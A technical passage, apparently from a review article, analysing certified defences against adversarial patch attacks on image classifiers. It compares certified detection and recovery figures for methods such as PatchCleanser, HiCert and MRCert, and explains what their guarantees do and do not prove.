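*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement with no second round, with a certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Its masks overlap so that exactly k masks hide any given patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the one-mask predictions disagree and some label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

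The rule works against an attacker who turns every exposed prediction into "cat", because the k sheltered predictions remain "dog" and so "dog" appears exactly k times. But an attacker can also leave some exposed predictions unchanged.

In the dog photograph example with k = 1, only mask A of the three hides the patch. The attacker leaves the prediction under B at "dog" and changes the one under C to "cat", so the votes are dog, dog, cat. The defence returns "cat" because it is the label that appears exactly once, even if the classifier was right under every mask on the clean photograph. With k = 6, the attacker needs exactly six exposed predictions to be "cat" while the rest stay at "dog". A certificate is supposed to hold against any attacker, even though finding pixels that do this to a real classifier may be difficult.

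The theorems in the paper's appendix establish how many masks it takes to hide every patch k times, but not that the voting rule returns the correct label. A better voting rule wouldn't provide that guarantee either. The dog and cat example at the start of this section still applies when groups of k masks replace single masks, provided that no mask can hide both patches. The attacker can make the votes for the two animals identical, and then no rule that uses only the votes can return the correct label for both.

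The 75.5% therefore should not be compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1% as a certified recovery figure. If the check behind it is that every one-mask prediction on the clean image is correct, it is a certified detection figure. In one of the paper's own comparisons, using each mask six times gave the same certified accuracy as using it once, 78.6% against a 3% patch. This fits that reading, because a repeated mask only repeats its prediction and adds no evidence about which label is true.

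The claimed reduction in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues stress that their method's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number, but their method uses many more masks. For a 2% patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, only 16 pixels wider than the patch, and their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for sixfold coverage. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 classifier runs on most clean pictures and never more than 666 if it stores its results.

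### When the patch is not one small square

The certified recovery figures above assume a single square patch of known maximum size. PatchCleanser's certified recovery falls from 68.2% to 49.8% when it must cover every 1% rectangle instead of only a 1% square.

One per cent of the picture is 502 pixels, which an attacker could arrange in thousands of ways, from a line 1 pixel high and 224 wide to a 22-pixel square. Xiang and colleagues reduced these to six shapes (height × width): 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. A rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high, for example, fits inside the second shape because it can be at most 83 pixels wide (502 divided by 6 is just under 84). The defence builds masks for all six shapes, and a certificate requires the correct answer for every pair of masks in the combined set. The extra pairs account for the loss of 18.4 points.

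Two separate patches are harder still to defend against. To hide both, the defence must apply two masks at once in the first round and two more in the second, so the classifier has to be right with as many as four masks in place. With a set of 36 masks, the number of distinct masked copies to check would rise from 666 to 66,711. The defence certifies 45.8% of images against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square, which has the same total area.

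Certified recovery loses less accuracy on easier tasks. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, certified recovery accuracy was 96.6% against one 1% square patch, 91.8% against any 1% rectangle and 89.2% against two 1% squares.

Patch size matters at least as much as shape. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against a patch 64 pixels wide, compared with 62.1% against one 32 pixels wide. A defender who prepares for 64 pixels gets 46.1% even if every real patch is only 32 pixels wide, because the masks and the check are the same. At 112 pixels, half the width of the image, certified recovery was 20.5%. Clean accuracy was still above 80%, so a user could not tell from ordinary use how few images the guarantee covered.

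## How much certified accuracy recovery gives up, and why

A recovery certificate requires the classifier to label 666 masked copies of an image correctly. These include the 36 one-mask copies it must label correctly for a detection certificate, so with the same classifier and masks, every image that earns a recovery certificate also earns a detection certificate.

The reverse doesn't hold. For example, the classifier got the dog photograph wrong only when masks hid both the head and the legs. Recovery by double masking gives up exactly those images that the classifier gets right under every mask on its own but wrong under at least one pair.

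Xiang and colleagues compared the two guarantees on ImageNet, using a vision transformer, a 2% patch and the same masks for both. Minority Reports certified detection for up to 74.3% of images, and PatchCleanser certified recovery for 62.1%. So out of every 1,000 test images, about 621 had both certificates, 122 had only the detection certificate and 257 had neither. Roughly five in six of the images certified for detection could also be certified for recovery.

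The second mask lowers certified accuracy partly because it hides more of the picture, up to 16% instead of 8%. Two overlapping masks can also completely hide an object 97 pixels wide and 64 pixels high. There are more ways to fail, too, since a wrong answer on any of the 630 extra pairs loses the certificate.

The subset argument applies only to a detector that raises an alert at every disagreement. PatchGuard++ also requires the one-mask predictions to be confident, so an image can pass the two-mask check and still fail the PatchGuard++ check. The argument also does not cover strip voting, which relies on a different set of predictions.

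### Detecting two patches is as hard as recovering from one

The same reasoning extends to an attacker who may use K patches. A detector can apply every combination of K masks, repeats allowed, and raise an alert unless all the predictions agree. At least one combination hides all K patches, so the image has a detection certificate if the classifier is right under every combination.

Recovery needs K masks in each of its two rounds, so the classifier must be right under every combination of 2K masks, as Xiang and colleagues note. Zhou and colleagues likewise say in their 2026 paper that a masking defence against two patches needs two masks at a time to detect and four to recover.

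With a set of 36 masks, the relation looks like this:

| Masks applied at once | Distinct masked copies to check | Patches the check can detect | Patches it can recover from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 666 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 66,711 | 4 | 2 |

In the middle row, recovering from one patch and detecting two patches have the same condition, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is also a certified detection rate against two patches of 2% each. The detector would classify all 666 two-mask copies, return their label if they all match, and raise an alert otherwise. One pair of masks hides both patches and gives the correct label, so the copies can't all have the same wrong label.

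PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean images correctly, because it still returns an answer when some predictions disagree. The two-patch detector, which uses the same check, would give a correct label with no alert on only 62.1%.

The factor of two would appear in any defence, not just those that use masking. If one patch on a clean photograph of a dog and one patch on a clean photograph of a cat could produce exactly the same picture, a system that must always return a label can't recover both animals, because it gives that picture only one label. A detector can raise an alert on the picture and keep both guarantees. To defeat the detector, a single patch would have to turn the dog photograph into a picture that the detector labels "cat" without raising an alert, such as the clean cat photograph itself.

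A system can certify recovery from one patch on two photographs with different labels only if the photographs are more than two patches apart. For it to certify detection of one patch, and answer the clean photographs without alerts, they must be more than one patch apart.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

An error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr proved the corresponding result for image classifiers under attack in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021).

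The theorem holds for any metric, a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly). Suppose a detector is robust out to distance ε on some share of images, meaning that it labels each clean image correctly without an alert and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Then there is a classifier with no alert option that labels at least the same share of images correctly under every attack within ε/2.

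Tramèr gives the classifier explicitly. For an arriving picture x̂:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it raises an alert, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that raises no alert, and return the detector's label for that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

To see why this works, let x be a clean image on which the detector is robust up to distance ε, and let x̂ be an attacked version within ε/2 of x. If the detector returns a label for x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. Otherwise, the search will succeed because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and raises no alert. The search might find a different image x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ is also correct.

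Nobody can deploy this classifier, because step 2 searches every nearby picture, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. The theorem shows that the detector contains the information needed for recovery at half the distance, but not how to extract it efficiently. A second theorem turns a classifier that is robust to ε/2 into an equally inefficient detector that is robust to ε. That detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, the same loss as in the two-patch detector above.

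Tramèr used the first theorem to check published claims. Of 14 empirical detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes twice as large as those that reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 30%. Either the detector was an unreported breakthrough, or its developers had tested it against attacks that were too weak.

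Tramèr left adversarial patches as an open question because the usual measure of a patch, the number of contiguous pixels it changes, isn't a metric. Counting patches instead of pixels seems to be a simple way around this. The argument below extends Tramèr's and is not a result from his paper.

We can define the distance between two pictures as the smallest number of allowed squares that together contain every pixel where the pictures differ. This distance is zero only for identical pictures, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, because if one set of squares covers the differences between a and b, and another covers the differences between b and c, the two sets together cover the differences between a and c. Tramèr's proof therefore applies, and setting ε = 2 shows that a detector robust to two patches yields a classifier that recovers from one.

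The second theorem requires an image halfway between the clean one and the attacked one. If the attack uses two patches, undoing one of them gives such an image. So for patches too, detecting two patches and recovering from one are equivalent if computation is unlimited.

Recovery gives up a lot of certified accuracy. A 32-pixel colour square contains 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^7398 ways to fill it at each of 37,249 positions. Double masking can be understood as a substitute for trying every possible repair of the picture, and it takes far less computation. It blanks out one of 36 regions and checks whether the remaining predictions agree. The drawback is that the classifier must still predict correctly when parts of the picture are blank.

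Tramèr warns that his check means less for certified defences, since extra computation could plausibly produce better certificates. The published figures nevertheless fitted the theory closely. For small changes to every pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, the best certified classifier covered 39% of images at one distance, and a certified detector covered 37% at twice that distance. For patch defences, the check can serve as a rough plausibility test. A claim to detect two patches on far more images than anyone can recover from one deserves a careful look.

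### When a patch can replace the object

Suppose the dog is small enough that one patch can cover it and paint a convincing cat in its place. No defence can guarantee detection or recovery for the dog photograph while also answering the equivalent cat photograph correctly without an alert, because the attacked dog photograph is identical to the cat photograph. If the attacker would need two patches to make the swap, detecting a single patch is still possible in principle, but recovery for both photographs is not. Detection therefore has its advantage on objects too large for one patch to replace but small enough for two. For masking defences these size limits are larger, because the masks are larger than the patch.

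Detection and recovery also differ in practice when no certificate exists. If a patch covers the object with meaningless colours, a detector may well flag the image as suspicious, but a recovery system has to label an object that is no longer visible. Huang and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring detection.

One experiment tested the effect of object size by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures and padding them back to 32 × 32 pixels, while keeping the patch at 5 × 5. At the original size, PatchCensor certified detection for 88.9% of pictures. PatchGuard, an earlier recovery defence that masks the part of the picture with suspiciously strong evidence for one label, certified 53.2%, and de-randomized smoothing certified 51.9%. At 20 × 20, PatchCensor still certified 66.6%, but PatchGuard fell to 10.8% and de-randomized smoothing to 1.0%.

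The voting rule explains the last figure. De-randomized smoothing used strips 4 pixels wide, so a 5-pixel patch can touch 8 of the 32 strips, and the true label needs a lead of more than 16 votes for certification. Only 23 strips touch a picture 20 pixels wide. Even if the blank strips cast no votes, the true label can lose at most three of those 23 votes to a rival.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in full-size photographs. They divided ImageNet pictures into five equal groups by the size of the box around the object. In the group with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, PatchGuard 18.7% and de-randomized smoothing 11.0%. On PartImageNet, where they used the size of the object's largest part, the figures were 72.6%, 24.2% and 16.2%.

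These figures are poor estimates of how much accuracy recovery itself gives up. Both recovery defences classify from small pieces of the picture, which is a particularly bad way to find a small object, and PatchCensor also had a much stronger network. The comparison didn't include double masking, which leaves most of the picture visible, so a drop to 1% seems unlikely with that method.

### Which figures can be compared

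The 12-point gap between 74.3% certified detection and 62.1% certified recovery comes from a controlled comparison, but it doesn't account for alerts on clean images. Minority Reports certifies the most images when every disagreement triggers an alert. Under that rule, a clean image gets the correct label without an alert if all its predictions are correct, which is also the condition for a certificate. The share of clean images labeled correctly without an alert therefore equals the share certified, except for the rare image that the classifier gets wrong only when nothing is masked. At 74.3% certified detection, the detector should label only about 74% of clean images correctly without an alert, compared with 83.9% labeled correctly by PatchCleanser.

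Xiang and colleagues also compared the two defences at equal clean accuracy. When Minority Reports is set to ignore enough weak disagreements to reach about 84% clean accuracy, its certified detection accuracy falls to about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's for recovery, which is the stronger guarantee. Minority Reports has higher certified accuracy only when its operator accepts more alerts on ordinary pictures.

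The table compares these results with two other pairs, all on ImageNet. "Clean" is the share of unattacked images that get the correct label with no alert. The two certified columns give the share of images with each kind of proof, and a dash means the defence was not built for that guarantee. Each patch covers 2% of the image.

| Defence | Model | Patches | Clean | Certified detection | Certified recovery |
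|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, strictest rule | Vision transformer | 1 | about 74% | 74.3% | – |
| Minority Reports, matched clean accuracy | Vision transformer | 1 | about 84% | about 60% | – |
| PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 1 | 83.9% | – | 62.1% |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | BagNet | 1 | 60.9% | 39.0% | – |
| PatchGuard | BagNet | 1 | 54.6% | – | 26.0% |
| ViP, detection | Masked-autoencoder transformer | 1 | 74.6% | 74.6% | – |
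| ViP, recovery | Masked-autoencoder transformer | 1 | 70.4% | – | 40.3% |
| ViP, two-patch detection | Masked-autoencoder transformer | 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | – |

PatchGuard and PatchGuard++ give a second estimate of the gap. Both come from the same research group and use BagNet, which sees only small windows of the picture. PatchGuard++, which certifies detection, has a certified accuracy 13 points higher than PatchGuard, which certifies recovery. This is close to the 12-point gap for masking with a transformer, but the rules of PatchGuard and PatchGuard++ differ in more than the guarantee, so the two estimates may agree partly by chance.

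ViP's 34-point gap is much wider. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie started both defences from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct pictures with most of their tiles missing. Their detector hides a block of 3 × 3 tokens at a time, about 5% of the picture, while their recovery defence uses voting over strips 19 pixels wide. This difference in method probably explains most of the gap. PatchCleanser did far better with an ordinary transformer, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also ranks masking above voting for recovery of a single label.

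Voting does have one advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that its strips don't depend on the size of the patch. The same running system certifies 45.0% of images against a 1% patch, 40.3% against a 2% patch and 35.6% against a 3% patch. PatchCleanser's operator must assume a patch size in advance. Li and colleagues point to this assumption when they acknowledge PatchCleanser's much better recovery rate.

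They also report a clean accuracy of 83.7% for their detector, ignoring alerts, and describe its certified accuracy as approaching that figure. If alerts count as errors, the detector's clean accuracy is 74.6%, the same as its certified accuracy. Under the strict rule, these two accuracies are equal for *every* detector, good or bad, so a small gap is no evidence that a detector sacrifices little accuracy for robustness. ViP's recovery defence is a more useful comparison. It never raises alerts and labels 70.4% of clean images correctly, only about 4 points below the detector's 74.6%.

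Comparisons across papers can be more misleading. In their main results, Huang and colleagues list PatchCensor's 69.4% certified detection on ImageNet beside recovery defences that certify between 14.0% and 22.9%, and they conclude that detection may be more practical. They caution that the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. But their list omits PatchCleanser, a recovery defence that they mislabel elsewhere as a certified detection method. Including it shrinks the gap between PatchCensor and the best recovery defence from about 46 percentage points to about 7.

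A large gap in a paper should therefore prompt readers to check whether both figures use the same base classifier and patch, whether the recovery method uses most of the picture or only a strip of it, and whether the detector's clean accuracy counts alerts as errors. HiCert's 82.0% is 20 points higher than PatchCleanser's figure, but that gap doesn't account for how often HiCert raises alerts on clean images.

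The loss also depends on the task, because recovery can't give up much where it already succeeds on almost every image. PatchCleanser certified recovery for 96.4% of images on the ten-class ImageNette and 98.0% on Flowers-102, which covers 102 kinds of flower, so a detector could add at most 3.6 and 2.0 points. On CIFAR-100 it certified 69.2%, which leaves much more room for improvement. Someone with an easy recognition task may gain almost nothing by choosing detection, and can test this by running the one-mask and two-mask checks on their own labelled images.

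### ViP's test with two patches

Li and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to certify detection of two patches on ImageNet. Their method uses one large mask in place of two small ones. The patches may be at opposite ends of the picture, so the mask can wrap around the edges, as if the left side were joined to the right and the top to the bottom.

A 32-pixel patch touches at most three of the 14 tokens along each axis. If each axis wraps around into a ring, the starting points of two patches are at most 7 tokens apart by the shorter route, so a stretch of 7 + 3 = 10 tokens covers both. A wrapped mask of 10 × 10 tokens can therefore cover any two patches, and for every possible pair, at least one of the mask's 14 × 14 = 196 positions does so.

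This takes few model runs, but each mask hides 100 of the 196 tokens, or about half the picture. Two separate 3 × 3 masks would hide at most 9%, but there are 10,440 ways to place them. The certified accuracy reflects the missing half:

| Largest area each patch can touch | Share of picture hidden by the mask | Certified detection of two patches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 tokens | 41% | 42.0% |
| 3 × 3 tokens | 51% | 33.3% |
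| 4 × 4 tokens | 62% | 23.9% |
| 5 × 5 tokens | 73% | 14.1% |
| 6 × 6 tokens | 86% | 4.8% |

How the models were trained made a large difference. For patches that touch up to 3 × 3 tokens, a standard vision transformer certified 12.5% of images, and DeiT, a transformer whose training images were altered more heavily, certified 26.4%. The masked autoencoder certified 33.3%, which makes sense because it was trained to fill in missing tiles. None of the three was trained further for this test.

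PatchCleanser's 62.1% can be compared with ViP's 33.3% because recovery from one patch has the same condition as detection of two. The comparison isn't exact, since the networks and their training differ, but it suggests that using 666 copies with two modest masks certifies far more images than using 196 copies with half the picture missing. A defender who has the compute for the extra runs should probably use pairs of masks.

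Hiding more of the picture isn't always so damaging. For a single patch, Li and colleagues also tried a mask that spans the full height of the picture and moves only sideways. It hides three of the 14 columns of tokens, or 21% of the picture, which is more than two of PatchCleanser's masks combined. Certified detection fell by only 4 points, from 74.6% to 70.6%. The mask needs 12 positions, and for the smallest patches it cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds. The small loss suggests that the number of ways to place the masks matters as well as the amount they hide, and a pair of masks can be placed in a great many ways.

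### Several labels, pixels and boxes

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended recovery to classifiers that list every kind of object in a picture instead of giving it one label. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing defence to each one. Results are given as average precision, a score that combines how many of the listed objects are present with how many of the present objects are listed. With PatchCleanser as the defence, average precision on clean pictures from the MS-COCO benchmark was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for an undefended model, and certified average precision was 44.9%. On PASCAL VOC, another benchmark of everyday scenes, the clean score was 92.6%, compared with 96.1% undefended, and the certified score was 56.0%. The defended scores are for recovery, but the subset argument applies to each yes-or-no question, so a strict one-mask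 detector with the same classifier and masks would certify at least as many of the answers.

In semantic segmentation, every pixel gets its own label, such as "road" or "sky", so certificates apply to pixels. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura and colleagues (2023) developed demasked smoothing, a defence that hides parts of the picture, fills the gaps with a separate image-completion model and segments the completed copies. Detection needs only one copy in which the patch is fully hidden. Recovery uses a majority vote, so most copies must hide the patch, which leaves less of the original picture in each copy. On ADE20K, a benchmark of varied scenes, the defence certified detection for a little over 60% of pixels against a 1% patch, and recovery for a little under half against a 0.5% patch. Recovery did worse even against a patch half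 the size, so the gap would presumably be wider at equal patch sizes.

For object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find, certified recovery has outperformed certified detection, the reverse of the usual order. DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal (2021), and ObjectSeeker, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), both defend against patches that make a detector miss an object. DetectorGuard runs a separate patch-resistant check for objects and raises an alert if it finds one without a box. ObjectSeeker runs the ordinary detector on masked copies of the picture and merges the boxes, so it recovers the missing object. Its certified robustness was roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than DetectorGuard's, or two to six times as high, with a loss of about one point on clean pictures. This is partly because recovering a missed object is easier than recovering a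 label. ObjectSeeker can keep a box that appears in any masked copy without determining which copies are reliable, but its guarantee doesn't cover boxes an attacker adds for objects that aren't there.

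## What a verdict proves about an image in use

Certified accuracy is measured on labelled, clean test images. A deployed system receives an unlabelled image x̂ that may already contain a patch, and it can't check whether the clean version x would have been certified.

### What each output establishes

Suppose x̂ is either a clean picture or a clean picture with one allowed patch. If a detector using the plain rule raises no alert, the unmasked prediction and all 36 one-mask predictions are the same label, L. At least one mask hides the patch, if there is one, so the prediction under that mask depends only on clean pixels. The absence of an alert therefore proves that the base classifier gives the label L to the clean picture under at least one of the 36 masks.

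If the clean picture has a detection certificate, all its one-mask predictions are correct, and so is L. If it doesn't, L may be wrong, but it must still be a label that the classifier predicts for the clean picture under some mask. An attacker can get a dog labelled "toaster" without an alert only if one of those predictions is "toaster".

An alert proves only that the predictions disagree. A patch may have caused the disagreement, or the classifier may have been inconsistent on the clean image. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues ran the plain rule on clean ImageNet images, and about 241 in every 1,000 set off an alert. The classifier had labelled 132 of these correctly and 109 incorrectly, so almost half of the alerts were for images with real classification mistakes that no attacker had caused.

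A recovered label gives the user even less information about whether it is guaranteed to be right. PatchCleanser returns a label for every image, and the user can't tell from the output whether the guarantee applies. If the clean version of the image was among the 62.1% with two-mask correctness, the label is right. Otherwise it may be wrong.

### The mud turtle

Huang and colleagues found a photograph that defeats their detector, PatchCensor. It shows a mud turtle, and ImageNet has a separate class for terrapins, which look much the same. On the clean photograph, 69 predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", so PatchCensor gave the correct label but raised an alert because the predictions disagreed. On the patched photograph, all 122 predictions were "terrapin", so it gave the wrong label without an alert.

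(The total of 122 is probably 121 mask positions plus the unmasked prediction, which is what PatchCensor would use against patches 33 to 48 pixels wide.)

This doesn't contradict the detection theorem, which covers only clean images that the classifier labels correctly under every mask. The classifier mislabeled this image under 53 masks. As in the example where mask B hid the dog's head, the attacker can put the patch where the classifier is already wrong under the masks that hide it, and then only has to change the other predictions.

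If the system ran the certification check on the patched photograph, using the predicted label in place of the true one, the photograph would pass, since all 122 predictions agree. The theorem would then guarantee that any patched version of this photograph either gets the label "terrapin" or raises an alert. The clean photograph counts as one of those versions, because it differs from the patched one only inside one allowed square. The clean photograph raises an alert, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help someone looking at the patched photograph.

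### A guarantee about many pictures

Huang and colleagues accept that neither PatchCensor nor any earlier certified detector can give a guarantee for a single picture in use, and they offer a statistical guarantee instead. When the prediction that the patch can't touch is wrong, they argue, the cause is the imperfect classifier, not the attacker. A defender can measure how often this might happen by testing clean, labelled images. PatchCensor's certified detection accuracy on ImageNet is 67.1% without fine-tuning. If the pictures in use come from a similar distribution to the test set, a wrong label can therefore get through without an alert on at most 32.9% of them.

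Certified recovery has a related weakness, since a label can be stable and still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, 99.8% of the clean pictures that passed PatchCensor's check had the correct label, compared with 97.9% for PatchGuard and 97.1% for de-randomized smoothing. When the pictures were shrunk to 20 × 20 pixels, PatchCensor stayed at 99.8%, while PatchGuard fell to 78.7% and de-randomized smoothing to 83.1%.

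The results are weaker on ImageNet, where 73.5% of clean images passed PatchCensor's check and 91.4% of those had the correct label. So about 64 in every 1,000 images got a wrong label and no alert, even without an attack.

The statistical bound is sound, but it applies to the pictures the system receives as a whole rather than to any particular one. An attacker who can choose which road sign to deface will choose one without a certificate. The attacker can't influence the classifier's answer when a mask hides the patch, but can choose where to put the patch, and therefore which of the classifier's existing mistakes to exploit.

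The 67.1% figure is also not the probability that a label returned without an alert is correct. Suppose an attacker patches 1,000 pictures, 671 of them certified. The attacker might trigger alerts on all 671 and cause wrong labels without alerts on the other 329. Every label returned without an alert would then be wrong, although the guarantee would still have held.

### HiCert and the images that earlier detectors leave out

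HiCert, from December 2025, improves the bound by certifying more images. It tolerates wrong one-mask predictions if their confidence is below the threshold τ, and it raises an alert on any prediction with confidence below τ. The attack on the turtle would fail if all 53 "terrapin" predictions had confidence below τ, because the prediction under a mask that hides the patch would still be below τ and trigger the alert.

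The certificate doesn't depend on the unmasked prediction, so it can also cover images that the classifier gets wrong. A certified misclassified image raises an alert even without a patch, and an attacker can't remove the alert while the label stays wrong. The cliff warning sign labelled "no limit" lacked this protection. Detectors that require every one-mask prediction to be correct can certify almost no misclassified images, whereas HiCert at τ = 0.8 certified 67.6% of the misclassified images in ImageNet.

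The table gives results for clean ImageNet images with the same transformer and a 32-pixel patch. All figures are percentages of the whole test set. The "certified" column includes misclassified images, so it can exceed the transformer's accuracy of 82.5%.

| Detector | Certified detection | Right, no alert | Wrong, no alert | Right, alert | Wrong, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 17.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
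| Plain rule | 69.3 | 69.3 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 81.6 | 61.4 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 13.8 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 1.1 | 40.1 | 16.5 |

With HiCert at τ = 0.8, an attacker could get a wrong label through without an alert on at most 6.2% of images that resemble the test set, compared with 30.7% under the plain rule. When nobody is attacking, labels without an alert are correct 97.5% of the time with HiCert and 91.3% with the plain rule.

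As a tradeoff, HiCert answers without an alert on only 43.5% of clean images, compared with 75.9% for the plain rule. At τ = 1, it would raise an alert on every image and be useless as a detector.

HiCert's results against stronger attackers are also incomplete without the alert rate. When the patch grew from 16 to 112 pixels, HiCert kept more than 90% of its certified accuracy on ImageNet, while the plain rule kept 65.6%. In another test, replacing a single square patch covering 1% of the image with two squares of the same total area lowered HiCert's certified accuracy only from 82.0% to 80.2%. But the share of correctly labelled clean images that set off an alert rose from 47.1% to 61.2%. HiCert seems to maintain its certified accuracy against harder threats mostly by raising more alerts.

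Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors, using 500 images from each of three datasets. They ran the attack from 80 random starts per image, with 150 steps each, and counted a defence as broken on an image if even one wrong label got through without an alert. On ImageNet, HiCert at τ = 0.8 withstood the attack on 94% of images, the plain rule on 67.2%, and PatchGuard++ at the same threshold on fewer than half. The attack optimised its patches against the base classifier without using knowledge of the detectors, so a tailored attack could succeed more often. It could hardly do much better against HiCert, because the proof alone covers about 94% of ImageNet images.

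HiCert still does not certify the picture that arrives. If it raises no alert, the user learns that, under some mask, the classifier gives the clean picture the label L with a confidence of at least τ. This is a stronger guarantee than the plain rule gives, but classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. The classifier labelled one ImageNet photograph of a combination lock "padlock" with 95% confidence when a mask hid the dial. If an attacker put a patch on the dial to get the label "padlock", even a threshold of 0.9 would not guarantee an alert.

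### Certifying the picture that arrives

The alternative is to run a recovery check on x̂ itself. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the standard way to use robustness certificates in general. The system tests each input, which may already have been altered, uses the prediction if the test succeeds, and abstains otherwise. The test must cover a set of images around x̂ that is sure to include the clean original.

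Removing a patch changes pixels only inside the square it occupied, so if x̂ is a patched version of x, then x is also a patched version of x̂. If a check proves that no allowed patch can change the label the system returns for x̂, the system must return the same label for x. Yatsura and colleagues introduced this use of certificates to patch defences, along with the round-trip certificate, a proof that a clean image and all its patched versions would each be certified in use.

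Voting over strips can provide both. With strips 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, an image gets a recovery certificate if its leading label is more than 100 votes ahead. The same test works on a received image, with the winning label in place of the true one. A round-trip certificate needs a larger lead, because the patch may have reduced it by 100 votes before the image arrives. The clean image must therefore lead by more than 200 votes, out of only 224.

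Double masking has higher certified recovery accuracy, so it would be the natural choice, but it can't certify the images that matter most, those whose unmasked prediction a patch has changed. In their MRCert paper of October 2026, Zhou and colleagues consider the obvious version of the check, which requires all the two-mask predictions on x̂ to match its unmasked prediction. Suppose a clean image x passes, and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the unmasked prediction. When a mask hides the patch, the classifier still predicts the original label, which differs from the new unmasked prediction, so the patched image fails the check.

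The check fails whenever a patch changes the classifier's label on a certified image. Double masking still recovers the correct label, but it gives the user no way to know that it has. Leaving the unmasked prediction out of the check would help only if the patch also left every masked prediction unchanged.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert gets around this by treating a picture differently depending on whether it appears to contain an effective patch. It works as follows, and may use the same mask more than once:

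1. If every two-mask prediction matches the unmasked one, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added to it. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
4. Otherwise, return the unmasked prediction.

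A label from step 1 gets a certificate if every three-mask prediction also matches it. A label from step 2 gets one if the prediction under some single mask stays the same whichever *three* masks are added. Labels from the last two steps never get a certificate.

The certificate for step 2 is the new part, since it can apply to a picture whose patch has fooled the classifier. Say that M₁ is the mask that passed, with label L, and let z be any picture that differs from x̂ only inside one allowed square. The clean original is one such picture. Let M₂ be a mask that covers this square. With M₁ and M₂ both applied, x̂ and z are identical, so z also gets the label L, and it keeps that label whichever two masks are added. Now run MRCert on z:

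- **If step 1 returns a label**, all the two-mask predictions match it. The prediction under M₁ and M₂ is one of them, so the label is L.
- **If step 2 returns a label**, the mask that passed keeps its prediction when M₁ and M₂ are added. That prediction is L.
- **If step 3 returns a label**, the pair that passed also keeps its prediction when M₁ and M₂ are added, which makes four masks. The label is again L.
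- **Step 4 is never reached**, because M₁ and M₂ would already have passed step 3, or M₁ alone would have passed step 2 if it covers the square by itself.

The system therefore also returns L for the clean original. Three added masks are needed because one must cover the difference between the two pictures, leaving two for the tests in steps 2 and 3.

A round-trip certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every combination of four masks. The defender doesn't know in advance which mask will hide the patch, so any mask must be able to serve as M₁. PatchCleanser needs the same condition to recover from two patches.

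A certificate from MRCert shows that the patch, if there is one, has not changed the system's answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the system certified "terrapin" for the patched turtle, the certificate would prove that MRCert also returns "terrapin" for the clean photograph, and both answers would be wrong. The proof also assumes that every input is either clean or a clean picture with one patch of the allowed size. The system can't verify this from the picture, and the certificate doesn't hold if there is a second patch or a larger one.

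### What the extra certificate costs

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, the faster version of double masking, using the same transformer for both. They also included a strip-voting defence. These are the results on clean ImageNet images:

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified recovery | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
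| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Strip voting | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert has almost the same clean accuracy as PatchCURE, but its certified recovery is 5.7 points lower for the smaller patch and 13.9 points lower for the larger one, because a clean image must withstand three masks instead of two. Against 32-pixel patches, only about one image in six is proven to keep its certificate under attack.

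For MRCert, the gap between the last two columns reflects certificates that an attacker might be able to remove. At 32 pixels, 39.5% of clean images would get the correct label and a certificate if nobody attacked. An attacker might be able to remove the certificate from more than half of these images, but could not change their labels.

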